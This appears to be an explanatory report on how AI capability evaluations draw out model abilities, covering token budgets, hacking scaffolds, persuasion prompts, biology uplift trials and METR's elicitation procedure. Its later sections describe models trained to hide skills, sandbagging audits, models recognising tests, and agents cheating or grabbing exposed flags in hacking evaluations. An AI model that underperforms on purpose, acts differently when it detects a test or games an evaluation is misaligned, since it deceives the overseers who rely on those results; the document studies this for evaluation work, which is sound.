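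A fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first because long tasks usually need more tokens. For each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in any successful run with the time the task takes a person. Token use grew as a power of human time, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person 60 times as long needs about 18 to 60 times as many tokens. On "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert roughly 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens.

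For individual tasks, the time a person would need is only loosely related to the number of tokens an agent uses. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), 11.1% of the coding tasks that experts rated at over an hour used fewer tokens than the average task rated at under 15 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest hacking tasks every time within 2.5 million tokens. More tokens don't remove every obstacle. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which used a public collection of mathematical programming puzzles, found that the main limit on harder problems was models' unreliability, not a steep rise in tokens per success.

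A cap can also make progress look slower. Suppose last year's model can't do tasks longer than one hour at any budget, and this year's can do ten-hour tasks but runs out of tokens after three hours' worth of work. The measured horizon triples even though the real one has grown tenfold. For models released in the year before AISI's follow-up, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A difference of that size would shorten AISI's February 2026 estimate of the doubling time from 4.7 months to about three. AISI keeps the 2.5-million cap for its long-running trend to compare new models with old ones, and it acknowledges that the cap understates what the models can do.

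AISI finds that newer models turn extra tokens into larger gains. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds no consistent trend in the gain per token, but it does find that the largest useful budget has grown over time. Under either finding, evaluators have to keep raising their token caps.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* adds that using more compute because a task is larger is different from using more to do better on the same task. People also need more time for larger tasks. A 50-million-token run is therefore not necessarily excessive, and at about $10 it costs far less than a day of an expert's time.

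The models in these studies are no longer the strongest. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), both models solved a better-defended simulated network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

### How to read a capability curve

AISI calls a plot of score against budget a capability curve. METR (2026) similarly describes ability as a curve over money, time or tokens, and expects an agent's curve to flatten sooner than a human's on most current tasks.

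If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the final score is only a lower bound. McFadyen and colleagues call a curve flat when its slope over the last doubling before the cap is below one point per tenfold increase in budget. A curve that gains 0.2 points over that doubling is flat, because its slope is 0.7 points per tenfold increase, but one that gains 1 point has a slope of 3.3 and is still rising. By this standard, all ten models tested on AISI's separate hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens.

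A flat curve shows that more tokens won't raise the score in this set-up, but a different set-up might. On HealthBench, every model's curve flattened within the usual 16,000 tokens. But splitting the full budget into ten separate attempts and counting the best answer raised the share of tasks on which a model beat a fixed quality mark from 50.1% to 78.4%.

The stopping rules may also have flattened some curves. To avoid waste, the software ended a run when an agent gave three equivalent answers in a row. On HealthBench, FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, between 92% and 100% of the unsolved runs ended this way rather than by running out of tokens. A higher token cap wouldn't have helped these runs, but a prompt that pushed the agent to try a new approach might have.

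These curves can't fall, because a task stays solved once the agent has submitted a correct answer. More tokens can lower the score when only the model's final answer counts, as in *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), where two open-weight models did best on competition mathematics with about 12,000 tokens of reasoning and got worse beyond that. Counting any correct submission suits hacking, where the attacker can recognise a success and stop, but it overstates a model's usefulness when the user can't tell which of several answers is right.

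AISI is now trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by finding the point at which more tokens no longer let a model solve harder tasks. Evaluators would have to find this budget again for each new model, which takes more tokens than the budget itself. Smaller runs are enough for some purposes. Jorgensen and colleagues could tell successive generations of models apart from 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens, whereas the full evaluation took five runs on each of 107 tasks at 50 million. But they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve, and those tasks matter most in a dangerous capability evaluation.

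### Budget compared with wording

The token budget seems to change scores much more than magic phrases and personas do. Tips, threats and expert roles mostly moved average scores by a few points in either direction. Larger budgets added about 12 points on two of AISI's five non-hacking benchmarks and multiplied the estimated hacking horizon by seven.

The comparison is rough because the experiments had little in common. Most wording trials used multiple-choice exams, on which a model has little use for a million tokens, while the budget studies used mostly long tasks with many chances to recover from mistakes. AISI also multiplied some budgets by several hundred, and a change of persona can't be scaled in the same way. Finally, the budget studies gave credit for any success along the way, so extra tokens could not lower a score, whereas a new phrase can.

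The effects of wording and budget can also depend on each other, since some phrases make a model use more tokens. To separate the two effects, a tester would have to run several prompts at several budgets on the same tasks.

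## What happened when set-ups were varied in tests of hacking, biology and persuasion?

In hacking tests, tools and repeated tries have raised some models' scores from almost zero to the maximum, while rewording the prompt has mattered mainly when it added information the model needed. In persuasion experiments, an instruction that made one group of models more convincing seems to have made some later models less convincing. In biology tests, people who used AI models often scored lower than the models did alone, so the user is also part of the set-up.

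### Project Naptime

In 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests, and concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to disrupt hacking or the defence against it. One test concerned buffer overflows, flaws that let a program write more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. The model received the source code of a flawed program and had to reply with an input that exploited the flaw. It couldn't run the program, and the answer format left no room for reasoning. GPT-4 Turbo scored 5% on this test.

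Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, argued that these conditions were unrealistically hard, because a human expert would form a hypothesis, test it and try again. Their scaffold, Naptime, let the model reason at length and gave it a code browser, Python and a debugger, which shows what a program does while it runs. The model could take up to 16 steps, and Naptime automatically checked whether an exploit worked. To measure the effect of retries alone, the team also ran Meta's original prompt up to 20 times per task.

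| Model | Original prompt, one try | Original prompt, 20 tries | Naptime, one try | Naptime, 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1% | 19% | 4% | 21% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2% | 20% | 71% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0% | 1% | 1% | 26% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1% | 2% | 40% | 99% |

With Naptime, GPT-4 Turbo scored 71% on a single try and 100% with ten tries. With the original prompt, it scored only 20% even with twenty tries. The test gives half credit for an input of about the right length, and all of the model's successes with the original prompt were of this kind, so it got half credit on about 40% of the tasks and fully solved none.

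Retries helped some models far more with Naptime. Given 19 extra tries, Gemini 1.5 Pro gained one point with the original prompt and 59 points with Naptime. The experiment doesn't show which part of Naptime mattered most, because it added tools, feedback and room for reasoning all at once. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from Naptime. According to Glazunov and Brand, a model needs a certain level of ability before it can chain several tool calls together reliably.

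Wording had a large effect on one model. Neither Meta's prompt nor Naptime's mentioned that the task required exploiting a memory flaw, and from the logs, this omission appeared to hold the smaller models back. The team added one sentence telling the model to find a vulnerability and exploit it to reach the top score. Gemini 1.5 Flash's score with 20 tries rose from 26% to 72%. This gain is far larger than any average effect of a tip or a persona, but unlike those, the added sentence told the model what the task was. GPT-4 Turbo solved every task without it, presumably because it could infer the goal from the code.

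A second test asked models to crash a program through more complicated memory errors. Several changes contributed to the rise in the top score from 24% to 76%, which is usually attributed to Naptime. GPT-4 Turbo, which reached the 76%, had scored 16% in Meta's paper. Its score with the original prompt doubled to 32% when the team added a tool that detects memory errors more reliably. With Naptime, it scored 36% in one try and 76% in 20 tries.

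The team then noticed that many of the programs had an unintended weak point that made them easy to crash. After they removed it, GPT-4 Turbo scored 55% with Naptime and 20 tries, compared with 12% for one try with the original prompt. This 43-point rise was still large, but smaller than the original 60 points. Glazunov and Brand thought that such agents still needed substantial progress before they could help working security researchers, who first have to work out where in a large system to look.

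### What each change added on InterCode

Later in 2024, Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, tried to do for InterCode-CTF what Naptime had done for Meta's tests. Their best agent, which used GPT-4o to act and OpenAI's o1-preview to plan, solved 81 of 85 tasks. The team then undid one improvement at a time, allowing five tries per task in each case.

| Change to the best agent | Tasks solved (of 85) |
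|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| GPT-4o makes the plan instead of o1-preview | 79 |
| No planning step | 78 |
| No extra software packages | 78 |
| Commands stopped after 10 seconds instead of 5 minutes | 78 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 |
| No enforced output format | 73 |
| The smaller GPT-4o-mini reasons and acts | 71 |

Enforcing the output format, which ensures that the scaffold can read the model's commands, raised the number of tasks solved by eight, almost as much as using GPT-4o instead of its smaller version. The other changes each lowered the number by two to four, differences small enough that they could be due to chance.

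The improvements may still be useful despite these small losses, because an agent with five tries and every other feature can often make up for one missing part. The same part might help a bare agent much more, as extra tries did for the standard ten-step agent. The team thought its most important improvement was having the agent write out its reasoning before each command, but it didn't test the best agent without that step. A more complex scaffold, which tried out five possible commands at a time and kept the two most promising, did no better than the simpler one.

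Memorised answers could have inflated all of these scores. As a check, the team told an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, and it got nine right. It found seven of them within one or two turns, which the team took as a sign that those tasks were easy. The check didn't show whether memorisation had raised the scores, but memorisation is unlikely to explain most of the improvement, since GPT-4o had the same training when it solved only 26 tasks with the standard agent.

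*Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gain with a different method. The team first quizzed five models on hacking techniques. The models did well when they could choose the right technique from a list, but poorly when they had to work out which one fitted a situation. The team therefore built a scaffold that looks up relevant techniques in a database and offers better interactive tools. The scaffold raised the number of solved InterCode tasks from 39 to 73 out of 100, and using OpenAI's reasoning model o1 added another 11.

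### Opening the test to outsiders

A team that tests only its own agent can't tell how much better someone else's might do. So in March 2025 Palisade opened two hacking competitions to outside AI teams, with $7,500 in prizes. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes the results.

The first competition had 20 challenges in code-breaking and program analysis. The organisers set the difficulty so that Palisade's agent from the InterCode study would solve about half. The agent solved 14, and four of the seven AI entries solved 19.

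Three of those four took very different amounts of work. One team spent about 500 hours on a custom scaffold, an individual spent 17 hours adapting existing ones, and Palisade's second entry was simply Claude Code with a prompt for hacking challenges. The test was probably too easy to show any difference between them. The individual changed the prompts to discourage the agent from guessing flags, make it inspect the task before choosing a strategy, and recommend tools that were easier for the model to use.

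The second competition had 62 challenges, which were more varied than those in the first. The 500-hour scaffold solved 20. Of Palisade's three agents, Claude Code solved five and the others solved three and two. About two-thirds of the challenges required the agent to interact with an external machine, and Palisade hadn't designed its scaffold for that. If Palisade had been the only tester, the best recorded score would have been five out of 62, and nobody could have identified the cause from the score alone.

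Outside teams don't guarantee a thorough search, because the result depends on who enters. Palisade invited nine startups that build hacking agents, and none accepted, although another joined uninvited. The competitions also don't separate the effect of a scaffold from the effects of the prompts and hours of work that went into it.

### The joint testing exercise

The government institutes' joint exercise started from a reasonable set-up and changed one thing at a time, whereas Naptime and Palisade's agents started from set-ups that held the model back. Seah and colleagues report tests of two open-weight models, which they call Model E and Model F, on InterCode and the harder Cybench. The UK's AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran each task ten times, giving the models a command line and Python. They then varied the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts, the token budget and the temperature,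 which controls how random the model's choice of words is.

In a statistical analysis of all the runs, the choice of benchmark mattered most. Neither changing the prompts nor removing a tool had a significant effect. Temperature had a significant effect only for Model E.

One alternative prompt added instructions on how to reason, and the other asked for step-by-step reasoning and included a worked example. On InterCode, Model E scored 67.5% with the standard prompt, 62.0% with the reasoning instructions and 62.8% with the worked example. Model F scored 56.5%, 55.6% and 50.8%, in the same order. On Cybench, both models scored around 10% or less with every prompt. These results don't support the habit of adding reasoning instructions, but they don't establish that such instructions lower scores, because the differences could be due to chance.

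The prompts did change how the agents behaved. Model F gave up in about 40% of its failed runs with the standard prompt and in 30% to 33% with the reasoning instructions. This extra persistence didn't lead to more solved tasks.

The institutes removed either the command line or the Python tool, while the prompt still told the agent it had both. The agents usually worked around this, for example by running Python from the command line. Success rates fell only slightly, although Model E struggled more without the command line. However, the workarounds used many more tokens. On InterCode, removing the Python tool increased token use at least thirteenfold for both models.

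On InterCode, raising the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 more than doubled the number of different commands Model E tried per run and lowered its average score by 39%. Temperature had little effect on Model F, perhaps because its other settings excluded unlikely words. Using a single temperature for both models would therefore have tested Model F fairly but might have tested Model E poorly.

If one success is enough to count a task as solved, the number of attempts mattered more than the prompt. Model E succeeded in some of its ten runs and failed in others on 49% of the InterCode tasks, and Model F did so on 57%. If the models solved these tasks half the time on average, counting any success in ten runs would raise Model E's score by about 25 points and Model F's by about 28, compared with the average over all runs.

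Doubling the token budget from 2.5 million to 5 million barely helped, even though Model E had used up its budget in about 81% of its failed Cybench runs. According to the transcripts, Model E mostly used the extra tokens to repeat itself. In 55% of its runs, it repeated nearly the same reasoning from one step to the next, and in 29% it made an identical tool call at least three times in a row. Model F, by contrast, often stopped long before it reached the limit.

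Stronger models can respond differently, as AISI found when its newer models kept improving up to 50 million tokens. A stronger model is more likely to notice that an approach has failed and spend its remaining tokens on another. Similarly, GPT-4 Turbo could make good use of the tools in the Naptime experiment, but the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo could not. Gains also depend on the baseline. GPT-4 Turbo gained so much from Naptime partly because Meta's test had ruled out reasoning and tools, whereas Models E and F had both from the start.

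The exercise tested only two models and two alternative prompts, and some failures had nothing to do with either. One InterCode task referred to the file "encrypt.py" as "encrypt.txt", and this mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail. Testing a dozen better-chosen prompts might have revealed a larger effect, but correcting the file name would certainly have taken less work.

### How agents get their flags

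A set-up can also raise a hacking score without bringing out more hacking skill, as happened with the easily crashed programs in Meta's test. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined the logs of 1,435 attempts at 240 challenges from four collections, including InterCode and Cybench. The six models tested included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Two language models labelled every step of each attempt and judged whether the agent had exploited the target before the flag appeared.

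Depending on the collection, only 62% to 87% of the recovered flags followed a demonstrated exploit. In many of the other cases, the agent found the flag exposed in the challenge's files or output. Memorisation seems to have been rare. Human reviewers checked the 127 flags that first appeared in a model's own reasoning and found that the model had worked out 115 and recalled nine from training. Security researchers who judged 92 attempts without seeing the automatic verdicts agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that a solution was genuine.

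When Milner and colleagues counted only flags with a demonstrated exploit, every model's score fell by 17% to 23%, and the ranking of the models changed. This weakens the rule that a success always proves the capability. An agent that happens to find an exposed flag has shown that it can search files, but not that it can break into anything. Extra tries and tokens give an agent more chances to find such shortcuts as well as the intended solution, so testers need to check how it obtained the additional flags.

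### One instruction, opposite results in persuasion

Prompt wording is more likely to matter in tests of persuasion, because these tests measure the effect of the model's own words. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), almost 77,000 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about a political issue. They rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group that had no such conversation.

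The basic prompt told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Other prompts added a strategy from research on persuasion, such as telling stories or moral reframing, which means appealing to the listener's moral values. The most effective prompt told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence, and it raised the persuasive effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, a gain of 27%. The study estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only 1.6 points. Some prompts did worse than the basic one, including moral reframing and deep canvassing, a technique that campaigners use in long, sympathetic conversations.

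The information prompt seems to have worked because it led models to make more checkable factual claims. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 per conversation with this prompt and fewer than ten with the others, but the share of claims that fact-checking rated as accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Inaccuracy itself didn't seem to persuade people. When the team told a Llama model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive.

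*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the information prompt on newer models. Its two experiments had 19,145 participants and covered two American issues, the minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants. The first used exactly the same information prompt as Hackenburg and colleagues. The table shows how much a conversation changed the share of people who took the chatbot's side, in percentage points compared with a control group.

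| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 | +0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 | +1.8 |
| Grok 4 (first experiment) | 14.8 | 15.6 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 | -4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | +2.9 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | -2.3 |
| Grok 4 (second experiment) | 10.4 | 13.7 | +3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | -9.4 |

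Averaged over all models, the information prompt had no clear advantage in either experiment. Chen and colleagues conclude that it helps Claude and Grok and hurts GPT, but the evidence for harm is stronger. In the first experiment, the gains for Claude and Grok were smaller than their margins of error, while GPT-4.1's loss was well beyond its margin. The estimates in the second experiment are less precise, and GPT-5's loss would be borderline on its own, but large losses in two successive GPT models are unlikely to be a coincidence.

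In Hackenburg and colleagues' earlier experiments, two OpenAI models, GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, were most persuasive with the information prompt. That advantage apparently didn't carry over to OpenAI's later models, so a difference between companies doesn't fully explain why the two studies conflict. The studies also differed in countries, issues and how they measured opinion, so differences between the models may not be the only cause.

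GPT-5's conversations offer a possible explanation. With the plain prompt, the model often urged people to act, for example by contacting a politician, and opinions changed more in conversations with such appeals. Opinions did not change more in conversations that cited more sources and numbers. The information prompt may therefore have replaced an effective approach with a less effective one. This is only a correlation, though, and GPT-5 may have urged people to act mainly when they already seemed convinced. Refusals can't explain the result, because only one conversation in the two experiments ended in a refusal to persuade.

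In the second experiment, GPT-5 could have looked like the most or the least persuasive of the four models, depending on which prompt the evaluator chose. An evaluator who used the best prompt from the earlier study would have recorded 11 points instead of 20.

### The user as part of the set-up in biology

In an uplift trial, researchers give some people access to AI models and others only the ordinary internet, then compare how well the two groups do. The participants write the prompts, choose which model to ask and decide which answers to believe. If the group with AI does little better, the reason may therefore be the models or the way people used them.

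In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) ran such a trial on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, sometimes with AI models and sometimes without. Another 47 people worked on longer coding tasks. They had scientific training and programming experience but little experience of complex biological experiments. Participants with AI access could use several models from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

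Access to the models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper describes this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself slightly more than tripled. On three of the four tests that experts had also taken, novices with AI models beat experts who had only the internet.

On several tests, the models did even better alone than when novices used them. The models received each written question in a single prompt with no worked examples, while the novices had ample time and could consult several models.

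| Test | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench (biology research) | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% on average |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 10.7% on average, 21.1% for the best model |

On the molecular biology test, models scored about half as well when working with a novice, possibly because novices didn't trust them enough. About 83% of novices tried to verify the models' output, and participants who deferred to the models more tended to do better. A beginner who checks a correct answer may wrongly reject it. Some participants had experience in prompt engineering or in evaluating language models, so familiarity with AI was evidently not enough to close the gap.

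Humanity's Last Exam is the clearest exception. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model is particularly useful on such open-ended questions. But a few participants found some of the exam's questions online, and the team stopped collecting data on the exam early, so the novices' advantage may be partly an artefact.

On one long virology task, access to AI models made no measurable difference. Novices scored 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. Both groups had received the key scientific paper, so the models had less to add. The researchers had also accidentally left a required section out of the participants' instructions, and missing information can spoil a test of people as well as a test of an agent.

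Of the trial participants with AI access, 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty with the models' safeguards. This evidence is indirect because it rests on what people happened to write about their experience, and it doesn't show that they could obtain anything they wanted. But it does suggest that refusals weren't the main reason novices scored below the models.

Written questions leave out the manual part of laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested that part with 153 novices, who worked in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together modeled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models, with the developers' safety classifiers switched off.

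In the group with AI models, 5.2% (four people) completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% (five people) in the internet group. These are too few people to rule out even a doubling or halving of the completion rate. The group with AI models did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), a difference that just missed statistical significance. A higher share of that group also completed each of 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis added after the trial, the team combined all five tasks and estimated that the models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

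Everyone received four hours of training in using AI models before the trial. Those with access sent an average of 23 prompts a day, yet they rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The transcripts show that they got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells. On a task that required designing genetic material, the models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies.

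Hong and colleagues describe this as a difficulty in eliciting accurate answers, but it's unclear how much of it was the users' fault. People who used the models more weren't significantly more successful at growing cells, and prior experience with AI made no clear difference either. These comparisons involved few people and only one task, so they could easily have missed a real effect of skill. A direct test would have an expert in both biology and prompting put the same problems to the same models. If the expert got correct answers, the novices' errors probably came from their prompting. Otherwise, they probably came from the models' limits.

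## How can testers tell whether they have drawn out enough?

Testers can't be certain they have drawn out everything a model can do, but they can often find out that they haven't. By reading failed runs, they can see which failures a little more work would have prevented. Researchers have also trained models to hide a skill, so that testers can try an elicitation method on a model whose true ability they know. In those experiments, training the model on a few correct examples usually recovered the skill, while prompting was much less reliable.

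### METR's procedure

In March 2024 METR published elicitation guidelines for estimating what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, without the tester having to do all of it. METR gives several reasons for counting abilities that a model doesn't show at first. Someone might steal the model and retrain it, or a user might find a prompt that the tester missed. An outside evaluator may also suspect that the developer has adjusted the model to fail the specific tasks in the evaluation.

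The tester needs a development set of tasks for practice and a test set to hold back until the end. The first stage is basic elicitation, in which the tester trains the model to follow instructions and use tools, then puts it in the best scaffold available. If the model is noticeably worse than its predecessors at simple things, such as calling a tool in the right format, the tester hasn't finished this stage.

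Next, the tester runs the development tasks, reads the failed runs and sorts the failures.

| Kind of failure | Example | What the tester does about it in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model refuses, or a bug cuts off the instructions | Fixes it, or counts the run as a success |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Leaves it as a failure |
| Tradeoff | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Either of the above, but must first have tried to fix it on the development set if it stays a failure |

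A spurious failure has little to do with a model's ability, and the same fix would help on almost any task. According to METR, an attentive person without expert knowledge can usually spot one, and the model tends to err in the same direction each time. For example, a model that always assumes its task is easier than it is has a spurious problem, while the problem is real if the model sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates its token use.

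The same test applies to missing knowledge. The failure is spurious if one piece of text added to every prompt, such as the date or an explanation of the tools, would supply what is missing, and real if each task would need its own hint. This helps separate fair prompt changes from unfair ones. The sentence telling Gemini 1.5 Flash to find and exploit a vulnerability would probably count as fair, because it was the same for every task and did not reveal any solutions.

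The tester keeps repairing and rerunning until no spurious failures remain on the development set and the tester has seriously tried to fix the main causes of other failures. If new kinds of failure keep appearing, METR allows the tester to stop after dealing with the five most important causes. The tester runs the test set only after this. If spurious failures still turn up there, the tester may repair them and run the task again, patch the run and continue from that point, or count the run as a success.

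Treating spurious failures as successes can overstate a model's ability. METR counts a failure as spurious if the model gave up with plenty of tokens left. But in the government institutes' joint exercise, new instructions made Model F more persistent, and it did not solve any more tasks than before. It is therefore better to rerun the task when possible.

METR also lists warning signs. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests the tester has fitted the agent to the practice tasks. Low scores on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation. If repeated runs of one task score 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, the task may be ambiguous or the agent may be crashing. Excluding or repeating runs should never lower the total score much, because a developer could otherwise do this to make a model look safer.

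At the end, the testers explain in writing why each imperfect run fell short. They also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. This is a modest claim, since METR accepts that another team trying 100 strategies might find a large improvement within a week. Ideally, another team also tries to improve the score. In Palisade's second hacking competition, an outside team did far better than Palisade.

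METR described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". It had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed that failures fall into these groups. The procedure also takes a lot of reading. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 test transcripts, which found refusals and faulty tool use among other problems. Many of the institute's transcripts run to dozens of pages, and it has since released software to help people read them. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, so testers need to read the successful runs too.

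### Why testers need separate tasks

Tuning a prompt on the test tasks inflates the score partly through luck, since the best of many prompts will look better than it is. Testers can also add hints about those tasks to the prompt. For example, a tester who sees an agent overlook a compressed file might add "always check for compressed files". The agent would then solve that task, but the advice may be useless on the next set. After many such additions, the prompt contains much of the solutions to the test tasks.

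Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and that a prompt is unreasonable if it effectively supplies the capability itself. For example, a tester checking whether a model can translate French words may ask it to act as a professional translator but may not include a French dictionary in the prompt.

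Leaving the prompt alone causes the opposite error. An untuned prompt was usually written for a different model, so any trouble the new model has with it is mistaken for a lack of ability. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this in *EvalDetectBench*, which measures how well models can tell a test from ordinary use. An earlier benchmark had selected five questions that worked well on GPT-4.1 and put them to every model. Li and colleagues instead chose questions separately for each model, comparing every combination of up to five from a list of 20 (21,699 combinations) on a fifth of the data. They then checked the best combination on held-back data.

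In this check, the tailored questions gave better results than the fixed ones on the held-back data for three of the four models, and did about as well for the fourth, GPT-5.4. The fixed questions understated models' ability by up to 0.08 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and nobody could have known beforehand which models they would suit.

Testers who hold back the test tasks must still decide how much other data they may use for tuning. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) examined claims that models could learn a task from a handful of examples. Researchers had often used many more examples to choose the prompt. Prompts chosen using only the handful barely beat random ones, so earlier work may have greatly overestimated what models could do from a few examples. In a dangerous capability evaluation, the right amount of tuning data depends on how much the attacker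 has, because a criminal group with hundreds of solved hacking challenges could also use them to tune a prompt.

AISI's July 2025 checklist for elicitation experiments includes similar precautions. Researchers first establish a baseline, the score with an ordinary set-up, since they can't measure an improvement without one. They decide what kind of analysis to do and run a small pilot, which can expose a broken tool before an expensive run. They also guard against leakage, where information about the test tasks gets into the tuning, and account for differences between the tasks used for tuning and those tested.

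The checklist also has researchers record methods that didn't work. AISI says this is to stop colleagues from repeating failed experiments, but the record also helps readers interpret scores. A reader who knows that a prompt was the best of 30 will discount its score more than if it was the only one tried.

Testers sometimes choose to tune less than they could. METR has not specifically optimised its two standard scaffolds for any family of models, according to its *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). This makes comparisons between companies fairer, but each model may score somewhat below its best.

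### Models with a known hidden skill

Careful reading and separate tasks can't reveal a method that nobody thought of trying. To find out how much an elicitation method misses, researchers build a model whose true ability they know. They train a capable model to give good answers when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it doesn't. The score with the password is the measure of the model's true ability. Other researchers then try to reach that score without the password.

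Greenblatt and colleagues did this with open-weight models of about seven billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. The hidden skills included programming, competition mathematics, finding mistakes in code, and answering multiple-choice exam questions. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning (training the model further on examples) often recovered most of the hidden performance with one good demonstration. The multiple-choice exam needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter gives the model much less to learn from than a whole program.

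The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. A locked model trained on a weaker model's demonstrations did better than the weaker model but often stayed far below its own true level, however many demonstrations it received. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens a 2024 evaluation in which Anthropic tried to draw out Claude 3's skills in hacking and weapons-related science by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

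The team also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This requires a way to check answers but no demonstrations, and it often recovered most of the skill. But it only works if the model already succeeds sometimes, and it did worse on mathematics, where the model, imitating a weak model, produced too few correct solutions to strengthen.

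Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, made hidden skills harder to recover. Besides ordinary password-locked models, they built some with circuit-breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing instead of only teaching it to give weak answers. They hid the models' ability to answer multiple-choice questions on knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction and to solve programming problems.

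They compared fine-tuning with prompting and activation steering, which both leave the model's weights unchanged. The prompting included giving worked examples and writing the first words of the model's answer for it. Activation steering adds a fixed pattern to the network's internal signals while it runs. On the multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both kinds of model, and steering failed. On the programming problems, only fine-tuning worked for the circuit-broken models. Combining techniques often helped.

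A tester who had checked a set of prompts only on the quiz would have trusted them too much. Prompting may have failed on programming because a program needs hundreds of correct steps in a row, while a quiz answer needs only one correct letter. If so, prompting may fail in hacking tests, which also depend on long chains of correct steps.

A larger experiment in December 2025 supports the case for fine-tuning. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, used versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a model about ten times the size of those in the 2024 study. Some versions hid an ability, and the team examining them didn't know which. Prompting was again unreliable. Training on a single correct answer from the evaluation in question restored full performance in every model that hid an ability. Training on different tasks didn't, and neither did training the model to stop refusing,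 which had worked for Hofstätter and colleagues on the programming problems.

The single example sometimes also raised the scores of models that weren't holding back. A jump in score after fine-tuning therefore doesn't prove that a model was holding back. It may only mean that the original prompt suited the model poorly, which is an ordinary elicitation gap.

A model that recognises a test might sandbag, or underperform on purpose, and its score would then be too low however well the tester had written the prompt. Current models can often recognise tests when asked. Li and colleagues gave 12 models records from tests and from ordinary use, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 at telling them apart, where 0.5 is chance. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. The study didn't measure whether models check for tests unprompted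 or change their behaviour when they recognise one.

### How realistic is a locked skill?

Under an ordinary prompt, a locked skill and one that is merely hard to prompt for both produce a low score, and a tester can't tell from the score that the model has the ability. A locked model scores low because of a single lock, which a little training can remove, whereas a model that does badly in an ordinary hacking test may have an unsuitable tool, a habit of stopping early and a poor grasp of its instructions all at once.

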